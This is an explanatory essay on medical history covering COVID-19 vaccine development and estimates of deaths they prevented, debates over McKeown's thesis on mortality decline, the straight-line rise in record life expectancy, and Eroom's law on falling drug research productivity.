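Much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was older than the virus. The first one approved after a full trial, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make the spike protein on the virus's surface. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to RNA keeps it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. A drug approved in 2018 already used fatty particles to carry RNA into cells. Researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned by 2017 how to lock the spike in the shape that antibodies need to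 recognise. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received it in March 2020. Development took 15 years if counted from Karikó and Weissman's paper.

The scale of funding was new. The US government committed more than $10 billion to its Covid-19 vaccine programme, and companies built factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They also overlapped stages of testing that are normally done one after another. A failed vaccine would have wasted a great deal of money, but the main trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people.

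The trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. In the Pfizer trial, 162 of about 18,300 people in the placebo group, or about one in 110, fell ill within a few months, compared with eight in a vaccine group of the same size. In the 1954 polio trial, one placebo recipient in 1,750 developed paralytic polio. If COVID-19 had been as rare, the Pfizer trial would have needed about fifteen times as many people to count the same number of cases in the same time.

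Fast approval had a precedent in the Salk polio vaccine, which US officials licensed on 12 April 1955, the day the trial's results came out. Within weeks, children fell ill because one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill all the virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that about 120,000 contaminated doses left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. The fault was in production, which the field trial could not have tested.

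### How many deaths did COVID-19 vaccines prevent?

In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million counting excess deaths instead of reported deaths from the disease. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) for the whole period to October 2024. They estimated that 57 per cent of those deaths were prevented after the milder Omicron variant arrived, which leaves about 1.1 million for the earlier period. The two teams' estimates for roughly the same months therefore differ at least thirteenfold.

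The Imperial group simulated the spread of the virus with and without vaccines, so its figure includes people whom vaccination protected indirectly. But indirect protection accounts for only about a fifth of the 19.8 million. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how many unvaccinated people would have caught the earlier, deadlier variants and how many of them would have died. Ioannidis and colleagues used lower fatality rates and did not simulate a larger wave of infections in a world without vaccines.

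The Imperial model's high estimate is probably too high because it assumes that people and governments would have behaved as they did, when many would have been more cautious as deaths climbed. The low estimate leaves out most of the vaccines' effect on transmission, which was considerable before Omicron, so it is probably too low. Nobody can observe what would have happened without vaccines, and a randomised trial can't settle the question because it measures how well vaccines protect individuals, not how they change the epidemic.

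### Vaccines since 2020

Manufacturers can still adapt a COVID-19 vaccine to a new variant in a few months. Vaccines for other diseases have mostly taken much longer. Regulators approved the first vaccines against RSV, a common lung infection, in 2023. Scientists had discovered the virus in 1956, and the vaccines depended on a stabilised protein developed in 2013. Regulators also approved the first chikungunya vaccine in 2023, about seventy years after scientists discovered that virus.

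A vaccine takes longer to test when the disease develops slowly, as tuberculosis does. In a mid-sized trial with final results in 2019, the vaccine M72/AS01E roughly halved the number of adults who developed tuberculosis of the lungs. Its large trial began only in 2024, partly because finding the money took years. That trial needs about 20,000 volunteers and several years of follow-up because few of them will fall ill in any one year.

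Preparation can cut the time needed to start a vaccine trial to a few days. In early 2025, Uganda began testing a stored vaccine against the Sudan strain of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak. Health workers then contained the outbreak so quickly that too few people caught the virus for the trial to determine whether the vaccine worked.

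## Whether medicine caused the long decline in mortality

Measles was one of many infectious diseases that became much less deadly before doctors could prevent or cure them. According to *Mortality in England and Wales from 1848 to 1947*, the age-adjusted death rate of men in 1947 was 42 per cent of its level in the late 1840s. Sulfa drugs and penicillin had been in use for only the last decade or so of that period. The British physician Thomas McKeown concluded that medicine had contributed very little to the decline.

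### McKeown's argument by elimination

McKeown developed the argument in articles from 1955 onwards and summed it up in two books, including *The Role of Medicine* (1976). He used the registered causes of death in England and Wales, which go back to the mid-nineteenth century. All of the fall in mortality between 1850 and 1900 came from fewer deaths from infectious diseases. He then compared when each disease declined with when effective treatments and vaccines arrived. He concluded that treatment had contributed nothing before 1900 and that vaccination had mattered only for smallpox, which accounted for about a twentieth of the fall.

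Tuberculosis was his most important case. According to Doctor Skeptic (2013), a medical blog, it accounted for nearly half of the fall in mortality in the second half of the nineteenth century, and its death rate was already very low when streptomycin arrived. In the United States, tuberculosis killed 194 people per 100,000 in 1900 and 71 in 1930, according to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*. The rate was about 40 in 1945 and 10 in 1955, so 84 per cent of the fall between 1900 and 1955 came before the drugs.

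McKeown next ruled out the other explanations. Cleaner water could reduce cholera and typhoid, but those diseases accounted for only a small part of the decline, and tuberculosis spreads mainly through the air. He gave little weight to the idea that the microbes had become less harmful. By elimination, he credited better living conditions, above all better food, which would have helped people resist infection. *The McKeown Thesis* (Colgrove, 2002) describes how this view became highly influential in the late 1970s, when many people doubted that medical care was worth its high cost.

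McKeown's conclusions for 1901 to 1971 were less one-sided. He credited nutrition with the decline in airborne infections, which accounted for nearly half of the total fall in mortality. He credited better hygiene with the decline in infections from water and food, which accounted for a sixth. He thought vaccines and drugs had probably caused the decline in a mixed group of other infections, which accounted for a tenth.

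This method's weakness is that it attributes to nutrition whatever the other explanations don't cover. According to Colgrove, critics objected that McKeown never tested the nutrition hypothesis rigorously and that the term "standards of living" combined several different things.

### An upper limit of 3.5 per cent

McKinlay and McKinlay (1977), in *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality*, applied similar reasoning to the United States, where the age-adjusted death rate fell from 17.5 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 5.4 in 1973. They examined ten infectious diseases that accounted for nearly 40 per cent of this fall: tuberculosis, pneumonia, influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough, scarlet fever, measles, typhoid, smallpox and polio. For each disease they chose the year in which a drug or vaccine came into wide use, such as 1930 for diphtheria, 1935 for pneumonia,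 1955 for polio and 1963 for measles. They then calculated how much of the fall in the disease's death rate came after that year.

Only polio showed a clear change of trend. To be generous, they credited medicine with the entire later fall in polio, pneumonia, influenza, whooping cough and diphtheria. The total was 3.5 per cent of the decline in mortality since 1900, which they considered a reasonable upper limit for everything medicine had contributed. Pneumonia accounts for more than half of this figure. It produced 11.7 per cent of the overall decline, and 17.2 per cent of its own decline came after 1935:

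0.117 × 0.172 ≈ 2.0 per cent

The limit is too low, partly because it excludes tuberculosis on the grounds that the death rate was already negligible when the drugs arrived. In 1945 tuberculosis still killed 40 in every 100,000 Americans, or more than 50,000 people a year. Counting its later decline would add about 3 percentage points to the limit, nearly doubling it. The limit also excludes conditions beyond the ten diseases, such as childbed fever and diabetes.

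Their data were also too sparse to reveal most changes in trend. They fitted curves to only nine or ten values between 1900 and 1973 and concluded that pneumonia deaths had declined smoothly. But yearly figures for influenza and pneumonia show that the decline sped up from 1938.

McKinlay and McKinlay make a stronger case about the years after 1950. They point out that 92 per cent of the fall in mortality had happened by then, before the steep rise in medical spending. By their figures, the death rate fell by about 2 per cent a year before 1950 and by 0.7 per cent a year from then until 1973. Some slowdown in absolute terms is inevitable as a death rate gets lower, but this one is in percentage terms too.

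### What would have happened without the drug

The more basic problem is that both arguments depend on comparing a drug's effect with a decline that began long before the drug existed. A drug that arrives late in the decline will account for only a small share of it, even if the drug works perfectly. Measuring its effect requires comparing the death rate after its arrival with what the rate would have been without it.

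Suppose a disease kills 200 people per 100,000 in 1900, and the death rate then falls by 3 per cent a year. In 1948 a drug comes into use, and the rate starts to fall by 15 per cent a year. *Progress Against Tuberculosis* (Office of Health Economics, 1962) gives roughly these rates of decline for tuberculosis in both Britain and the United States.

| Deaths per 100,000 | 1900 | 1948 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
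| With the drug | 200 | 46 | 7 |
| Without the drug | 200 | 46 | 32 |

By 1960 the death rate has fallen by 193, and 79 per cent of that fall came before the drug. Another 7 per cent would have happened after 1948 anyway, which leaves 13 per cent for the drug. Yet the drug has cut the 1960 death rate by four-fifths, and it has prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred between 1948 and 1960. In years of earlier progress, the lead by 1960 is

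ln(46.4/6.6) / 0.0305 − 12 ≈ 52 years

Each year adds a little over four years to this lead, so it is a large trend break but not a discontinuity. The years-ahead formula already subtracts progress at the old rate, so an earlier decline in mortality is not evidence against a jump.

The share of a decline that came before a treatment is a poor guide to how well the treatment worked:

| Disease | Share of the fall before treatment | Later fall expected on the old trend | Actual later fall |
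|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, US, 1900–1955 | 84% | 33% | 75% |
| Measles, US, 1920–1968 | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Childbed fever, England and Wales, to 1944 | about 0% | about 0% | 85% |

McKinlay and McKinlay rejected such comparisons, arguing that a fitted line is valid only within the period used to fit it and that errors grow quickly beyond that. This is a fair warning about long projections, but showing that a drug had no effect also requires some estimate of what would have happened without it. It is better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the projection, such as the randomised trial in which streptomycin halved deaths over a year.

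National figures for England and Wales also suggest that better treatment was helping tuberculosis patients survive longer. Doctors reported about 50,000 new cases a year throughout the 1940s and until 1952, according to the Office of Health Economics, while deaths were already falling quickly. Around 1948, Britain was also setting up the National Health Service and extending chest X-rays, and it later adopted the BCG vaccine. But if better living conditions or vaccination had caused the faster fall in deaths, new cases should have fallen too. More X-ray screening may have hidden some decline in new infections. The drug industry sponsored the Office of Health Economics, but these figures came from the government.

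New cases then fell to nearly 20,000 by 1960. Cured patients no longer infect others, so the drugs also caused some of this decline.

### Death certificates, public health and income

The historian Simon Szreter challenged McKeown's account of the nineteenth century in works including *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850–1914*. Colgrove explains that Szreter re-examined McKeown's data and found that McKeown had confused deaths from tuberculosis, bronchitis and pneumonia with one another. As a result, McKeown got the timing of tuberculosis's decline wrong and underestimated deaths from the other two diseases.

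Such errors matter because the whole argument depends on which diseases declined and when. If doctors start writing "bronchitis" on death certificates where they used to write "tuberculosis", recorded tuberculosis deaths fall even though nobody lives longer. *McKeown's "The Role of Medicine"*, a clinician's response from 1977, also warns that tuberculosis diagnoses on death certificates were much less reliable before about 1920.

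Szreter shifted credit from food to public health measures such as clean water and milk. He thought economic growth had often done harm, because cities grew so fast that many people lived in crowded, badly built housing. His account doesn't give curative medicine a larger role before 1900.

The demographer Samuel Preston raised a different objection in 1975, by comparing income and life expectancy across countries at several dates. People in richer countries lived longer at every date, but people in countries with the same real income also lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. If higher incomes and better food had caused most of the improvement, life expectancy at a given income would have changed little. The increase at a given income could have come from drugs, vaccines, insecticides or public health, and the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't test McKeown's explanation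 for nineteenth-century England.

### How many deaths did clean water prevent?

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, tried to measure the effect of clean water on mortality directly. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates. If clean water saves lives, deaths should drop in each city after it starts treating its water, compared with cities that haven't yet started. Using 13 large cities, they estimated that clean water caused 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936.

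Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, obtained the original data and found several problems. Correcting them one after another steadily reduced the estimated effect of filtration:

| Correction | Estimated cut in total mortality |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% |
| Missing deaths for Memphis in 1916 no longer counted as zero | 12% |
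| Population estimated in the same way for all years | 8% |
| Dates of filtration and chlorination revised | 4% |

In their *Comment* on this paper, Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted the Memphis correction and lowered their figure from 43 to 38 per cent. They also accepted that errors had greatly inflated their infant estimate, which fell from 35 to about 12 per cent, but they regarded the other changes as matters of judgement.

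The reanalysis's population estimates are better justified. For 1910 to 1917, the Census Bureau had assumed that cities would keep growing as they had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues instead used the 1920 census to fill in the years between 1910 and 1920. Their approach doesn't capture sudden changes, such as those during the First World War, but it avoids a change of method partway through the series.

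The dates are harder to settle. Philadelphia, for example, began opening filtration plants in 1902 but didn't complete the largest until 1909. Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every estimate fell within their original margin of error. This is weak support, because that margin runs from roughly 3 to 21 per cent, which includes the 4 per cent they were disputing.

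In a larger sample of 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, Anderson and colleagues found that filtration cut typhoid deaths by 36 per cent and infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent. It cut total mortality by only 1 or 2 per cent, which could have been due to chance. They found little evidence that chlorination, sewage treatment or rules for cleaner milk had reduced deaths. When the exchange appeared in a journal in 2022, Cutler and Miller still estimated 38 per cent, while Anderson and colleagues still found a benefit only from filtration.

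The infant figures also show why the earlier decline is a poor basis for comparison. Infant deaths in the 25 cities fell from 383 per 100,000 people to 80, and the researchers estimate that the 1940 rate would have been 97 without filtration. Filtration therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of the decline, though it lowered infant deaths in 1940 by 18 per cent.

A citywide average can hide larger benefits for some residents. NBER describes a related study in which chlorination cut deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent but had no visible effect among white infants. The same researchers found that, in the early American campaign against tuberculosis, opening a state sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4 per cent, and most other measures had little effect. So the large fall in tuberculosis before 1945 remains mostly unexplained.

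These results don't rule out a larger role for public health in the nineteenth century. By the early 1900s every major American city already had sewers, so the studies could not measure their effect. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin on 60 Massachusetts towns and cities from 1880 to 1920, where clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five and nearly half of the fall among infants.

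### What survives of McKeown's thesis

According to Colgrove, most historians still accept McKeown's claim that curative medicine contributed little to the decline before the middle of the twentieth century, but they reject most of his other claims. The cutoff should probably be somewhat earlier, because sulfa drugs began to lower total US mortality slightly in 1937. Before then, treatments such as insulin saved many patients, but too few to make much difference to total mortality.

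Nutrition may still have been important, but its share of the decline is unknown. Incomes, diets, housing and sanitation all improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is stronger against McKeown's wider claim that falling mortality caused the growth of Britain's population. In 1981 the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used parish registers to show that rising birth rates were the main cause.

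McKeown was right about the decline in tuberculosis before 1945 but underestimated the importance of the later decline. Ritchie and Spooner (2025), in *Once a leading killer, tuberculosis is now rare in rich countries*, attribute the early decline to better living conditions, nutrition and public health, and the drastic later reduction to antibiotics. In England and Wales, deaths from childbed fever had not undergone a long decline before the drugs arrived, so there was no such decline for living standards to explain.

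The thesis is weakest for heart disease. In 1977 McKinlay and McKinlay wrote that there were no specific treatments for heart disease, cancer or stroke comparable to those for infections. But US deaths from cardiovascular disease fell by more than half after 1960, which produced 70 per cent of the seven-year rise in life expectancy by 2000. The Incidental Economist's *To what extent is health care responsible for our longer lives?* quotes an estimate by David Cutler that medical advances caused as much as two-thirds of that fall, with less smoking the main other cause. Treatment of heart disease and stroke would then account for up to

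7 × 0.70 × 0.67 ≈ 3.3 years

of added life expectancy. Cutler's estimate applies the results of clinical trials to the whole population, so it will be too high if ordinary patients benefit less than those in trials. *Improving Health* takes a similar approach to medicine as a whole, estimating the benefit of each treatment separately and then combining them. This avoids having to guess how an entire death rate would have changed without medicine, but it requires good evidence on every important treatment and on how many people received it.

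## Why record life expectancy rose in a straight line

Better treatment of heart disease and stroke may have gradually added three years to American lives between 1960 and 2000. The highest life expectancy in the world has been rising gradually for much longer. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, identified the country where women lived longest in each year since 1840. Swedish women led in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women in 2000, at almost 85. Demographers call this maximum the record, although it can fall from one year to the next. The women's record rose by about three months (0.243 years) a year, and a straight line accounts for 99.2 per cent of its variation. The men's record rose slightly more slowly, by 0.222 years a year.

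Over the same period, experts repeatedly published limits to life expectancy. In 1928, when Americans could expect to live about 57 years, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, barring radical innovations. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990, a group led by Jay Olshansky wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years unless scientists learned to slow ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. Record life expectancy passed the limits published from 1928 to 1990 an average of five years after publication, though some newer limits still stood in 2002.

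### One line or several?

In *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, Vallin and Meslé (2009) extended the series back to 1750, left out data they considered dubious, and concluded that the line has several segments. The record was flat until the late eighteenth century and then began to rise. Their later article *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that it rose faster during the fight against infectious diseases than it has since, when most of the progress has been against heart disease and stroke.

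The demographer Ronald Lee tested the original data in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006). Record life expectancy for women rose by 0.24 years per year from 1840 to 1900, 0.27 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.23 from 1950 to 2000. The rise for men slowed much more in the last period, to 0.15. When Lee fitted a smooth curve to the women's data, the pace more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. But the pace varied so much from one 25-year period to another that Lee thought one could argue for either a straight line or a curve.

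The close fit to a straight line doesn't prove that the pace was steady, because almost any series that keeps rising will fit one well. If life expectancy rose by 0.15 years a year for 50 years, by 0.32 for the next 60 and by 0.22 for the last 50, the pace would more than double and then drop by about a third. A single straight line would still account for 99 per cent of the variation.

Smoking may explain part of the later slowdown. *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking* finds that the women's record rose by 2.2 years a decade between 1950 and 2019, and estimates that it would have risen by 2.5 without smoking. That would put women back on the original line, but not men, whose record would have risen by only 1.9 years a decade. Several segments therefore describe the history better than a single line, although the women's pace has varied much less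 since 1840 than the pace of improvement in most technologies.

### Why a breakthrough leaves no visible jump

Record life expectancy rose by 0.243 years per year, so a discovery would have to add about 2.4 years at once, on top of ordinary progress, to count as a discontinuity. Few discoveries could do this, because most diseases each cause a small share of deaths and the people a treatment saves later die of something else.

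Demographers can calculate the effect with a quantity called life table entropy. Let s(a) be the share of newborns who would survive to age a at a given year's death rates. Life expectancy is the area under this curve. If every death rate falls by a small fraction δ, s becomes s^(1−δ), which is roughly s − δ·s·ln s. Life expectancy then grows by the fraction δ·H, where

H = −∫ s ln s da / ∫ s da

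A 1 per cent fall in death rates at all ages raises life expectancy by some percentage, H. If the risk of death were the same at every age, H would be 1. If everyone died at the same age, H would be zero, because a person saved from one disease would die of another almost immediately. Rich countries are much closer to the second case. In the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, Oeppen and Vaupel give a rule equivalent to about 0.1 years of added life expectancy for each 1 per cent fall in death rates. At a life expectancy of 85, that makes H about 0.12.

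The same rule works for one cause of death if its share of deaths is similar at every age. Suppose a disease causes one death in twenty and a new drug halves its death rate. Death rates from all causes fall by 2.5 per cent, and life expectancy rises by

2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 years

This is about one year of progress along the line.

Treatments that save younger people add more to life expectancy. Sulfa drugs added an estimated half a year or so in the US, or about 0.2 years for each 1 per cent fall in mortality. That half-year equals about two years of progress along the record line. For American women, it equals closer to one year of progress, because they were catching up with the leading countries and their life expectancy rose by about 0.45 years annually between 1900 and 1950.

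The table shows what three imaginary cures would add if each reached everyone at once:

| Deaths prevented | Gain in life expectancy | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| A disease that kills 2% of people at about age 65 | 0.4 years | 2 |
| A disease that kills 2% of people as babies | 1.7 years | 7 |
| All cancer, heart disease and stroke | 5 years | 21 |

The figures in the first two rows are the share of people saved multiplied by the years each would gain, which is 22 for a Japanese woman aged 65 in about 2000 and 85 for a newborn girl. For the third row, La Télé's *Longévité au Japon* (2026) reports that a Japanese girl born in 2025 has a 39.7 per cent chance of dying of one of these diseases. Lowering all death rates by 39.7 per cent is equivalent to about fifty successive cuts of 1 per cent, each adding 0.1 years, and this last cure is the only one that would be a discontinuity.

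Treatments also take years to spread. Suppose a treatment would add one year to life expectancy once all patients receive it, and it reaches another tenth of them each year. It then adds 0.1 years of life expectancy per year, raising the pace from 0.24 to 0.34 for a decade before the pace returns to normal. That bend is barely visible on a graph covering 160 years.

The record also passes between countries, and eight have held it since 1840, including Norway, New Zealand and Iceland. When the leader's progress slows, another country can take over, and a jump in a country far below the record doesn't affect it. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, found the same effect among 450 regions of Western Europe. Progress slowed in the regions that had led in the 1990s, but life expectancy at the top of the ranking kept rising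 steadily because other regions overtook them. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. However, changes of leader can't explain why the women's national record has stayed smooth recently, because Japan has held it for 41 years in a row, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*.

Finally, most of the gain before 1950 came from fewer deaths at younger ages, while most of the gain afterwards came from longer survival past 65. Lee showed how much this shift mattered by simulating life expectancy for Swedish women. Starting from the death rates of 1861, he lowered the rate at each age by its average yearly percentage decline over the following century. Simulated life expectancy rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because fewer and fewer deaths among the young were left to prevent.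 In reality, death rates at older ages began to fall faster just as the gains among the young were running out. Lee could not explain why the two changes combined to give a nearly straight line.

### What a smooth total can hide

Many separate jumps can add up to a straight line. Suppose medicine and public health produce an average of five advances a year, at random times, and each instantly adds 0.05 years to life expectancy. Life expectancy would then rise by 2.5 years a decade, give or take about 0.35, and by 40 years over 160 years, give or take 1.4. The graph would look much like Oeppen and Vaupel's.

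Oeppen and Vaupel concluded from the straight line in record life expectancy that falling mortality was not "a disconnected sequence of unrepeatable revolutions". The line alone can't show this, because a long enough sequence of revolutions would produce it too. The underlying death rates are much less regular, and Lee's graphs for Swedish women show rates at individual ages falling rapidly in some periods and slowly in others.

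The line limits how large any one jump can have been. Its slope and closeness of fit imply that the yearly values typically lie about one year of life away from it. A sudden gain of five years would stand out, while the half-year gain from sulfa drugs is smaller than the usual scatter. This suggests that no single discovery transformed record life expectancy, though insulin could transform a diabetic child's prospects without visibly changing the graph. The line also can't show how much of the rise came from medicine and how much from food, income or clean water.

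### Has the rise slowed?

The women's record has fallen well behind the line since 2000. It was 84.6 years in 2000 and 87.33 in 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. Measured from 2000, the latest value is

(87.33 − 84.6) / 0.243 − 25 ≈ −14 years

COVID-19 explains part of the delay. Japanese women's life expectancy peaked at about 87.7 years in 2020, fell to 87.1 by 2022 and had not fully recovered by 2025. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Life Expectancy in South Korea, 2019–2022* reports that South Korean women's life expectancy fell from 86.47 to 85.62 between 2020 and 2022. It was back to 86.6 by 2025. But the slowdown began before the pandemic, since Japanese women reached their 2020 peak about seven years later than they would have on the straight line.

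Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from data for 1990 to 2019, which covered the longest-lived countries as well as Hong Kong and the United States. They judged "radical life extension", which they defined as a gain of at least 0.3 years a year, implausible this century. That is faster than Oeppen and Vaupel's line, so a country could fail this test and still be on the line. Their estimates of how many people will reach 100 are more informative. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, they expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to do so.

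Olshansky has long argued that entropy makes each further year of life expectancy harder to gain. Oeppen and Vaupel replied that in long-lived countries a steady percentage fall in death rates produces a steady gain in life expectancy. The risk of death in adults rises by roughly 10 per cent with each year of age, so if death rates fall by 10 per cent, a 70-year-old has the risk that a 69-year-old had before. Both arguments are partly right, because a 1 per cent fall in mortality now adds about half as much to life expectancy as it did when sulfa drugs arrived, but that gain should not shrink much further.

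To stay on the line, countries would need death rates to fall by about 2.4 per cent a year. Bonnet and colleagues found that in Western Europe, women's risk of dying between 55 and 74 fell by only 0.7 per cent a year in the 2010s, compared with 2.1 per cent in the 1990s, and rose in parts of Germany. The highest regional life expectancy for women rose steadily throughout, but by about 50 days a year rather than the 89 needed to stay on the line. For men, it rose by 64 days a year in the 1990s and by 96 in the 2010s, when the rise was faster than the men's line.

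Each of these figures describes the death rates of a single year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead estimates how long real generations will live, by combining deaths so far with forecasts for the survivors. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.243 of the original line, because a generation also benefits from progress made during its own lifetime.

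Such forecasts have been too low before. Five of the methods, tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, had average errors of 0.4 to 2.4 years. For people born in the next twenty years, the same methods fall 2.8 to 3.6 years short of the old trend, so errors as large as the earlier ones would not explain the whole gap. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from ages under five, for which deaths are already known. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement would raise the Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52.

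### What each side expects

Oeppen and Vaupel's line would reach 100 years around 2060. In 2021, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher still described the trend as unbroken in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*. They wrote that most children born this millennium would reach 100 if it continued, though they considered any forecast very uncertain. According to *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky expects life expectancy to plateau at around 88 years for women and 82 for men. Swedish men's life expectancy had already reached 82.52 by 2025. Japanese women's will pass 88 in 2029 if it keeps rising by 0.2 years a year, as it did in 2025.

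The original line would reach about 92 years in 2030. Japanese women would have to gain more than four and a half years of life expectancy in five years to match it, so the 2002 forecast is almost certainly wrong for the near future. Life expectancy could still return to its old pace of increase, but from a lower level than the line predicted. Bonnet and colleagues point out that many experts thought progress was over in the 1960s, just before deaths from heart disease and stroke began to fall, and suggest that advances against cancer and dementia could have a similar effect.

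The record could also rise faster if another country took the lead. South Korean women's life expectancy rose by 0.34 years per year between 2007 and 2020. If it returned to that pace while Japanese women's rose by 0.2 years per year, South Korean women would take the lead in about five years.

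## The falling number of new drugs per dollar of research

While record life expectancy rose by about three months a year, the drug industry's research spending grew exponentially. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, because computer chips had been improving exponentially over much of the same period.

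A halving every nine years is a fall of 7.4 per cent a year. From 1950 to 2010 it compounds to a factor of

2^(60/9) ≈ 102

Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the research cost of a new drug in 2010 at $2.17 billion, including failures. The trend line gives a cost of about $21 million for 1950, adjusted for inflation.

### What goes into the ratio

The ratio is the number of new active ingredients, chemical and biological, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year, divided by the industry's total research spending. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, so the ratio fell because spending rose.

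Using totals avoids having to decide which failures to count toward each drug's cost. Estimates of the cost per drug vary widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites an average of $1.3 billion for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and an average of about $2.8 billion for 106 products from ten large companies. These averages differ by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the hundredfold trend.

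Research takes years to produce a drug, so one could argue for dividing approvals by earlier spending. If approvals are constant and the natural logarithm of spending rises by g a year, a lag of L years multiplies the ratio by e^(gL). With g at 0.077 and a ten-year lag, every value is 2.2 times as high, but the ratio still halves every nine years. The lag affects the trend only when spending growth changes. If spending stopped growing in 2010, the simple ratio would level off at once, while the lagged ratio would keep falling until 2020.

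### Four proposed causes

Scannell and colleagues called their first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would be hard to sell if they had to beat the Beatles and every Beatles record were free. New drugs compete with old ones that remain just as effective after their patents expire and often cost about a tenth as much. Generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 per cent. Companies have little reason to work on diseases that already have good treatments, so they move to harder ones such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. Chemists discovered nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. The stock of good old drugs only grows, so this explanation fits a slow, steady decline.

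The second cause is that regulators became more cautious. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Later scandals led to further requirements, which officials rarely relaxed. Doctors in the 1950s could experiment on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable. Stricter rules surely raised costs, but the decline began before 1962, so that law can't be the whole explanation.

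The third explanation is a habit of responding to problems by adding money and staff, which companies could afford because returns on research were high from at least the 1960s until about 2000. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s but are now smaller than that spending. *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D* offers evidence for a version of this explanation that involves less waste, in which rational companies pursue more expensive ideas as demand for drugs grows. If a successful drug used to earn $1 billion and now earns $2 billion, projects expected to cost $1.5 billion per success become worth trying, and the average cost per success rises even though no idea has become harder to develop.

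The last cause is too much faith in brute-force testing of huge numbers of compounds against isolated molecules. Between 1950 and 2010, techniques such as DNA sequencing and automated screening came into use or became many times cheaper. Yet according to Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, the share of drugs that succeed in human trials stayed flat for fifty years. About 90 per cent of projects still fail in human trials.

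Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed. Some people say that researchers have already found the easiest drugs to discover. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, object that this explanation risks being circular, because the only measure of how hard the remaining drugs are to discover is usually the falling productivity itself.

### Why a better test can beat more compounds

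Scannell and Bosley's explanation concerns the laboratory models, such as cell cultures and diseased mice, that researchers use to choose drugs for human trials. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks drugs in the same order as tests in patients would. They measure predictive validity as a correlation and find that changing it by only 0.1 can matter as much as a large change in the number of compounds tested.

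A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the true benefits of candidate drugs follow a bell curve, and a model's scores have a correlation of ρ with them. If researchers pick the top scorer out of N candidates, its expected benefit, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

expected benefit = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N draws from the bell curve. It grows very slowly, from 3.85 for 10,000 candidates to 4.86 for a million:

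| Correlation | Candidates tested | Expected benefit of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.93 |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps almost as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

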